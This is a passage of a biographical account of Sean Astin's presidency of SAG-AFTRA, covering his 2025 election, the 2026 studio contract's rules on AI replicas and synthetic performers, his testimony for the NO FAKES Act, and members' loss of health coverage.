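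Astin also called on Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill unrelated to actors' likenesses or pay. It would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether these could cause catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a major cyberattack, and to be able to shut them down. SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, and more than a hundred people in Hollywood signed an open letter in its favor, while much of the technology industry argued that it would hold back useful research. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it covered models according to their size and cost and so could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Actors were effective advocates on replicas, where they had direct experience and an obvious stake, but they had no more standing on catastrophic risk than other concerned citizens.

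### The 2025 campaign

Astin announced in July 2025 that he was running for president. Drescher had not yet said whether she would seek a third term, and confirmed in August that she would not. Astin pointed to his years on the national and local boards and on five negotiating committees. He told The Hollywood Reporter that the moment felt like "a culmination of all that work", in an interview quoted in Celebitchy's *Sean Astin is running for SAG-AFTRA president* (2025).

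His slate, the Coalition 2025, again drew candidates from both of the old parties. Astin had come up through MembershipFirst, while Hurd, the candidate for secretary-treasurer, who was known for *Blindspot* and *Star Trek: Picard*, had come up through Unite for Strength. Fisher gave up the national post to run for president of the Los Angeles local because she was worried about how much production had left the city. The slate promised strong contracts, health care reforms, AI protections, better residuals, safe working conditions, and attention to the needs of each of the 25 locals.

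Astin's only opponent was Chuck Slavin, a background actor and performer in independent films who sat on the New England local's board. Slavin had run for secretary-treasurer twice before and never reached 8% of the vote. This time he ran as an independent alongside Peter Antico, a stunt performer and frequent candidate who was running for secretary-treasurer. In Erie News Now's *SAG-AFTRA 2025 Elections Underway* (2025), Slavin said that the union needed reform and that he didn't see it getting there "with the political parties". He complained that 90% of members weren't earning enough to get pension and health benefits. That figure may be roughly right, since the Associated Press reports that the vast majority of acting members make less than the roughly $27,000 a year needed to qualify for the union's health insurance.

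Slavin also wanted better residuals and stronger AI protections, so the candidates differed mainly on how to get them. The TV/Theatrical contract was due for renewal in 2026. Slavin said he would call a strike authorization vote before meeting the studios, to give the union more leverage. Astin told Lee (2025), in an interview for *'Lord of the Rings' star Sean Astin elected SAG-AFTRA president*, that no union or management should ever want a strike, which he called "the tool of last resort". He said he had "a very good feeling" about the next negotiation because both sides needed a good deal.

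Slavin's plan was less radical than it sounds, since an authorization vote doesn't start a strike. The union had held one before the 2023 talks, when Astin was on the committee, and his mother's guild had held one in 1986 without striking. But that September, *At SAG-AFTRA, a tough role awaits next leader* (Lee, 2025) reported that the industry had not fully recovered from the last strike, and that actors were worried about productions moving away, AI and the cost of health care. A strike threat is weaker when members have less work. An early vote could also have backfired if few members took part.

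### The result

Astin won on September 12, 2025, at age 54. He received 16,143 votes (79.25%) to Slavin's 4,228 (20.75%), according to Bleeding Cool. His running mate, Hurd, beat Antico by a smaller margin, 13,135 to 7,144. These totals suggest that roughly 3,000 people voted for Astin but not for Hurd, and that some of his support was therefore personal.

Turnout was 17.34%, down from 22.84% in 2023, according to Newser's *Actors Union Elects Sean Astin*. It was the lowest of the last five presidential elections:

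| Year | Winner | Votes | Share of vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Gabrielle Carteris | 14,674 | 50.85% | 20.11% |
| 2019 | Gabrielle Carteris | 13,537 | 44.05% | 21.17% |
| 2021 | Fran Drescher | 16,958 | 52.45% | 26.49% |
| 2023 | Fran Drescher | 23,080 | 81.39% | 22.84% |
| 2025 | Sean Astin | 16,143 | 79.25% | 17.34% |

Drescher got more votes in her narrow win over Modine than Astin did in his landslide. Only about one in seven of the more than 117,000 eligible members voted for Astin. Turnout was highest in 2021, when the two parties competed, and fell in both elections after they joined forces, probably because members have less reason to vote when they know who will win. The truce that Astin helped to build gave the union a more united leadership for bargaining, but it left him with a weaker mandate than his 79% of the vote implies.

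Slavin said his commitment to "transparency and member rights" was unshaken. The AMPTP congratulated Astin the same day and said it looked forward to working with him. Astin told Lee that people kept hoping he would find time to celebrate, but that celebrating felt like "a foreign thought".

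## President of SAG-AFTRA since September 2025

### Tilly Norwood and Sora

Astin had been president for about two weeks when Hollywood began arguing about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character who appears as a young woman in pictures and video. Eline Van der Velden, the Dutch producer whose company created Norwood, said at an industry event in Zurich in late September 2025 that talent agents were interested in signing the character. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood "is not an actor" and that the software used to create the character was trained on real performers' work without permission or payment. Van der Velden called Norwood a piece of art and denied that it was meant to replace anyone.

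Norwood is a synthetic performer because the character doesn't replicate any particular actor. The union reminded producers that the 2023 contract required them to give notice and bargain before using one. It had little other leverage, because the contract didn't require a studio to justify that choice.

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on September 30. Users soon made clips with Bryan Cranston's voice and face without his consent, and he took the matter to the union. In a joint statement on October 20, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Astin welcomed the company's commitment to an opt-in rule, which requires a performer's permission first, and said the NO FAKES Act would make such a rule law. Cranston was famous and had a powerful agency, so his success is weak evidence of how an unknown actor would fare.

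Delegates to the union's biennial convention that autumn chose the actor Linda Powell as executive vice president. In a podcast released in November (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), Astin said his priorities were the health and pension plans, AI and modernizing service for members. He gave TheWrap a longer list that included streaming pay, improving relations with talent agencies and fixing the casting process.

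### The 2026 negotiation

Astin chaired the committee that negotiated the 2026 TV/Theatrical contract, with Crabtree-Ireland again as chief negotiator. Preparations began in 2025 with meetings where members said what they wanted. Astin tried to attend all of them, in person in Los Angeles and on Zoom elsewhere, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The meetings produced "a very long list of proposals", and he told the committee that the studios would have to give sound reasons for refusing any of them. He told Backstage that the union would enter the talks with an open mind but could "hold strong when we feel we must".

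SAG-AFTRA's talks with the AMPTP opened in February, ran for five weeks and paused in March so that the AMPTP could negotiate with the Writers Guild of America. They resumed on April 27 and produced a tentative deal on May 2, almost two months before the old contract expired. *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) calls the negotiations "drama-free".

Members ratified the contract on June 4 with 91.42% in favor and a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The 2023 contract got only 78%, but about twice as many people voted. Roughly 18% of eligible members voted for the new contract, compared with about 30% for the old one. The low turnout makes the 91% less impressive, though low turnout after a quiet negotiation isn't a sign of discontent.

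| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Three years | Four years, to June 30, 2030 |
| Raises in most minimum rates | 7%, 4%, 3.5% | 3% a year |
| Studios' payment into the streaming fund for a hit | 25% of residuals | 35% of residuals |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a fixed schedule, a test of added value, arbitration |
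| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica that the studio didn't make itself | Fee open to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals |

The raises compound to about 12.6% over four years, less than the 15.2% over three years under the previous contract. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes 3% as the usual figure and attributes the 2023 raises to a long strike.

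The streaming payment applies only when at least 20% of a service's subscribers watch a film or show within 90 days of its release. If the actors are owed $1 million in residuals, the studio now pays $350,000 into the fund instead of $250,000. The union had wanted a lower viewing threshold, which would have included more titles, but accepted the higher percentage as a compromise.

Some of the smaller gains match Astin's original list. Producers must try in good faith to offer a live virtual audition to actors who ask for one instead of recording themselves at home, at least for the larger television roles. They also can't publish an audition tape without the actor's consent. The contract covers choreographers for the first time and sets up a parental leave fund.

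### The test for synthetic performers

In an interview in the Star Tribune's *Sean Astin's takes on the threat of AI* (2026), Astin said members had seen AI coming at least two years before the 2023 talks. But after the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood appeared, the union needed better rules for AI characters that aren't replicas of real people.

The new contract drops the word "performer" and calls such a character a "Synthetic". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a Synthetic as a character created by generative AI for a role in which the producer has hired no human. It must look like a real performer, and the producer must have intended this. It can't be recognizable as any particular person or have a human voice. A dragon therefore doesn't count, and on this wording, neither does an AI-generated face with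 a human actor's voice.

A producer who wants to use a Synthetic must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. The producers have also agreed that they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or show. They must show that value over both a live actor and a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the comparison with a replica narrows the use of Synthetics "in a very significant way", because replicas and Synthetics can do nearly the same things. The main advantage of a Synthetic is that nobody has to consent to it or get paid for it, and that shouldn't count as value to the film.

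If the union thinks a producer has broken these rules, it can take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages above what a human would have earned in the part. This is probably the most useful clause, because if damages were limited to the lost wage, a studio could use a Synthetic whenever it liked and at worst pay what the actor would have cost.

But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". A studio could argue that a cheaper character improves a film by freeing money for the rest of it. The union would surely reject that, but neither side can be sure what the phrase means until an arbitrator rules on a case. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some people within the union wanted tighter limits and warned that the studios would face little constraint. The union's leaders expect the clause to confine Synthetics to a handful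 of unusual cases.

The rules on replicas are firmer. Studios can now build a replica from a film's footage without scanning the actor, and the contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones. A studio can't use a replica during a strike to do work that the actor could refuse. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations.

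The weakest AI clause concerns training. If a studio sells an outside company a license to train a public AI system on its actors' performances, it must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss it. The actors have no right to refuse or to share in the fee, and the clause doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system.

### The four-year term and the pension merger

In 2026 the studios wanted a longer period without strikes from every union, and SAG-AFTRA agreed to a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. Critics inside the union objected that AI changes too fast for a contract that long. Their strongest objection is that SAG-AFTRA can demand notice, talks and arbitration over Synthetics but can't strike over them until 2030. Nobody can predict how good or how cheap these characters will be by then.

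SAG-AFTRA replies that the studios proposed the fourth year and that the union accepted only after they "made it worthwhile to members". Astin said that the AI terms put the union "in the vanguard" of what any industry wants. Neither point really answers the objection, which is about what happens if the terms turn out to be wrong. The union could have made a better argument, that a three-year deal would have left the actors to bargain alone in 2029, because the writers had ratified a four-year contract on April 24, before the actors resumed their talks. In 2023, the writers' strike had strengthened the actors' own.

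The contract also commits the two sides to merge the SAG and AFTRA pension plans, which have stayed separate since the unions merged in 2012. The studios will contribute an extra 1%, and the union expects to finish the merger by January 1, 2028. A few National Board members opposed the merger, although the board approved the whole contract with 89% of the vote. Some members of the SAG plan suspect they will be bailing out the AFTRA plan. Peter Antico, who lost to Hurd in 2025, called the merger a "recipe for disaster".

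They are suspicious because the trustees made cuts a few years after the unions' health plans merged in 2017, and those cuts dominated the 2021 elections. Leaders say that this merger differs from that one and that actuaries project the merged plan will be stable well into the future. Other employers who pay into the plans must still agree to the merger.

### Tax relief, production incentives and the AFL-CIO

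On March 26, during the pause in the talks, Astin, Powell and Hurd met privately with the Congressional Labor Caucus in Washington, according to SAG-AFTRA's *National Board Preps for Negotiations* (2026). They asked for the NO FAKES Act, a tax break for performers and a federal incentive for film production.

Performers have had a tax deduction for their work expenses since 1986, but only those with incomes of $16,000 or less can use it. An actor who earns enough to qualify for the union's health plan almost certainly earns too much for the deduction. The Performing Artist Tax Parity Act would raise the limit to $100,000 for a single person. Astin told Roll Call that an agent takes 10% of an actor's pay, a manager often takes another 10%, and after other costs an actor can end up with "25 cents on the dollar". Roll Call's *Sean Astin on being a leader during a time of upheaval* lists in its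 notes a June op-ed in which he and the actor Brooke Shields also argued for the change.

When Astin argues for production incentives, he prefers "the entertainment industry" to "Hollywood", a word he thinks some politicians instantly revile. He likes the longer term because it brings to mind people pushing dollies and putting up lights. He described arriving for two or three days' work at a studio in Bulgaria that looked exactly like Warner Brothers in Los Angeles. Other governments pay for this, and he wants the United States to compete. A subsidy race is expensive and has no obvious end, but it's hard to see how one country could opt out without losing jobs.

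In June he won the support of the AFL-CIO, the federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers. Delegates at its convention in Minneapolis unanimously passed SAG-AFTRA's resolution in favor of federal production incentives, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* magazine. They also elected Astin a vice president, on the slate of the federation's president, Liz Shuler. He is one of dozens of vice presidents, most of whom lead member unions, but the position gives him a seat on the executive council and allies who matter to politicians with no interest in actors.

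Astin's keynote speech on June 8 was about free expression and assembly, which he called "rights paid with blood", according to TheWrap's *Sean Astin Sounds the Alarm to Rally Unions on Free Speech Protections*. Three weeks later, he went to Congress to defend a bill that critics think endangers free speech.

### The NO FAKES Act

The bill would give every person a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could sue anyone who distributes an unauthorized replica, and platforms would be liable if they knowingly hosted one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Its supporters include the union, the studios' lobby, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI.

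Astin testified on June 30 before the House subcommittee that handles intellectual property. The House Judiciary Committee's *A Midlife Crisis?* (2026) lists five witnesses, including a lawyer for Amblin Entertainment, the company behind *The Goonies*. In *Testimony of Sean Astin*, he asks the members to imagine a performer who wakes up to find a perfect fake on their phone. Casting directors and producers can see it, and even the performer's family may hesitate for a moment before deciding that the performer would never say such a thing. Astin says the public has no duty to find out the truth and will "just keep scrolling".

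Astin's underlying argument is about property. Actors earn their living by letting employers use their voices and faces, so a contract can protect them on a job. Outside the job, Astin said of actors' voices and faces, "we do not own them". He applied the same argument to everyone, including teenagers humiliated by fabricated images. Many Americans may never own a house or much else, he argued, but they should at least own who they are. He insisted that progress needed to be civilized, but that technology wasn't the enemy.

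Another witness, Christopher Mohr, heads the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents more than 350 companies, including AI developers and publishers. He agreed that the harm was real and that a federal right was justified, but he disputed the idea that victims have almost no protection now (*Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, 2026). Existing laws cover false endorsements, defamation and unauthorized commercial use of a person's identity, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images. Victims can use these laws, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and publicity rights vary from state to state.

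Mohr's main objections concern liability and speech. Damages would run from $5,000 per work to as much as $750,000 for a service that made no good-faith effort to comply. A platform facing those sums would take down anything that drew a complaint, even if it was lawful or wasn't made by AI. The bill lets users contest a removal, but only with a notarized signature, and the procedure excludes many services, including most video-streaming services and app stores. He also complained that the bill would leave older state laws in force, so companies would have to follow those as well as the federal one.

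The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had criticized the 2025 version of the bill more strongly. It warned that platforms would have to install automatic filters that couldn't tell parody from fraud, that the makers of ordinary software tools could become targets, and that anyone claiming to be the victim of a replica could unmask an anonymous user without a judge's approval. The sponsors have since added the procedure for contesting removals and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions.

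In the Roll Call interview the day after the hearing, Astin responded by pointing to the bill's exemptions for satire, commentary and news. He also made a free-speech argument of his own, saying that a fake Astin who speaks on a hot-button issue has robbed the real one of his right to stay silent or say the opposite. This is loose as constitutional law, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private people who make fakes. It better explains why a fake can wrong someone even if it costs them no money. But Astin's answer doesn't address Mohr's point about removals. The satire exemption helps a comedian in court, but most comedians will never reach court if the platform has already deleted the video.

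The committee's vote cleared the bill for the full Senate, but a companion bill had not advanced in the House when Astin testified. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Scarce work and lost health cover

By late summer, the loudest complaints came from Astin's own members. In August, the comedian Cecily Strong protested that the health plan's switch to a new mental health insurer was costing people "hundreds to thousands of dollars" extra, according to *Cecily Strong Calls Out SAG-AFTRA's 'Dramatically' Increased Mental Health Prices* (Lindsay, 2026). Strong still had coverage, but more performers were failing to qualify for it. Coverage for 2026 required $28,090 in covered earnings or 108 days of eligible work, and more people were missing both targets as fewer productions shot for fewer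 days.

In late October, Cheyenne Jackson, an actor known for *American Horror Story*, started an Instagram campaign called "One Job Away" for performers who were a job or two short of qualifying. He said the problem ran "across the whole swath" of working actors.

Astin replied in a speech during the National Board's meeting that weekend. He told members that the people they elected did hear about their experiences, but that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch" (Fuster, 2026, *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*). The union could only use its leverage to keep a place for working performers in whatever the industry became. His answer was honest but offered members little comfort. Before the contract talks, he had told the Associated Press that he could fight equally hard for every member, but a contract mostly helps those who have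 work.

The board made his job harder. At the same meeting, it extended Crabtree-Ireland's contract through 2032, reportedly with a 15% raise on a salary of more than $1 million. A week later, on November 1, the union resumed expelling members who were at least 18 months behind on their dues, which it had stopped doing during the pandemic, and thousands lost their membership. There are decent arguments for keeping an experienced negotiator and for collecting dues, but both decisions came at a terrible time.

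On November 20, the board voted unanimously to create the President's Healthcare Task Force, which will campaign for universal healthcare. The task force will work with other unions, lawmakers and researchers and bring recommendations to the board. Astin said that the union's health plan was "healthy and strong" but that a "substantial majority" of members didn't qualify for it, and that very little could be done to cover them, according to Inquisitr's *SAG-AFTRA board creates universal healthcare task force* (2026). Chuck Slavin, his opponent in 2025, had campaigned on much the same complaint. The board also approved a new Netflix agreement that day, with an estimated $33 million in increased residuals, according to Patton's *SAG-AFTRA Launches Universal Healthcare Group to Lobby for Affordable Member Plans* (2026).

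A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA's health insurance situation so rough now* (2026) called the task force "a bit of a long-distance approach to a pretty pressing problem". That seems fair, since universal coverage would take an act of Congress and an actor who loses insurance in January needs a doctor before then. The earnings requirement is also due to rise 3% in January, to $28,933. The increase matches the annual raise in minimum pay, so it shouldn't hurt someone who works the same number of days at minimum rates, but the raise won't make up for getting fewer days of work. Of everything Astin has lobbied for, the production incentives come closest to addressing the cause of the problem, because they might create jobs.

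His two-year term ends in September 2027, when members next elect a president. The TV/Theatrical contract runs for almost three years after that.
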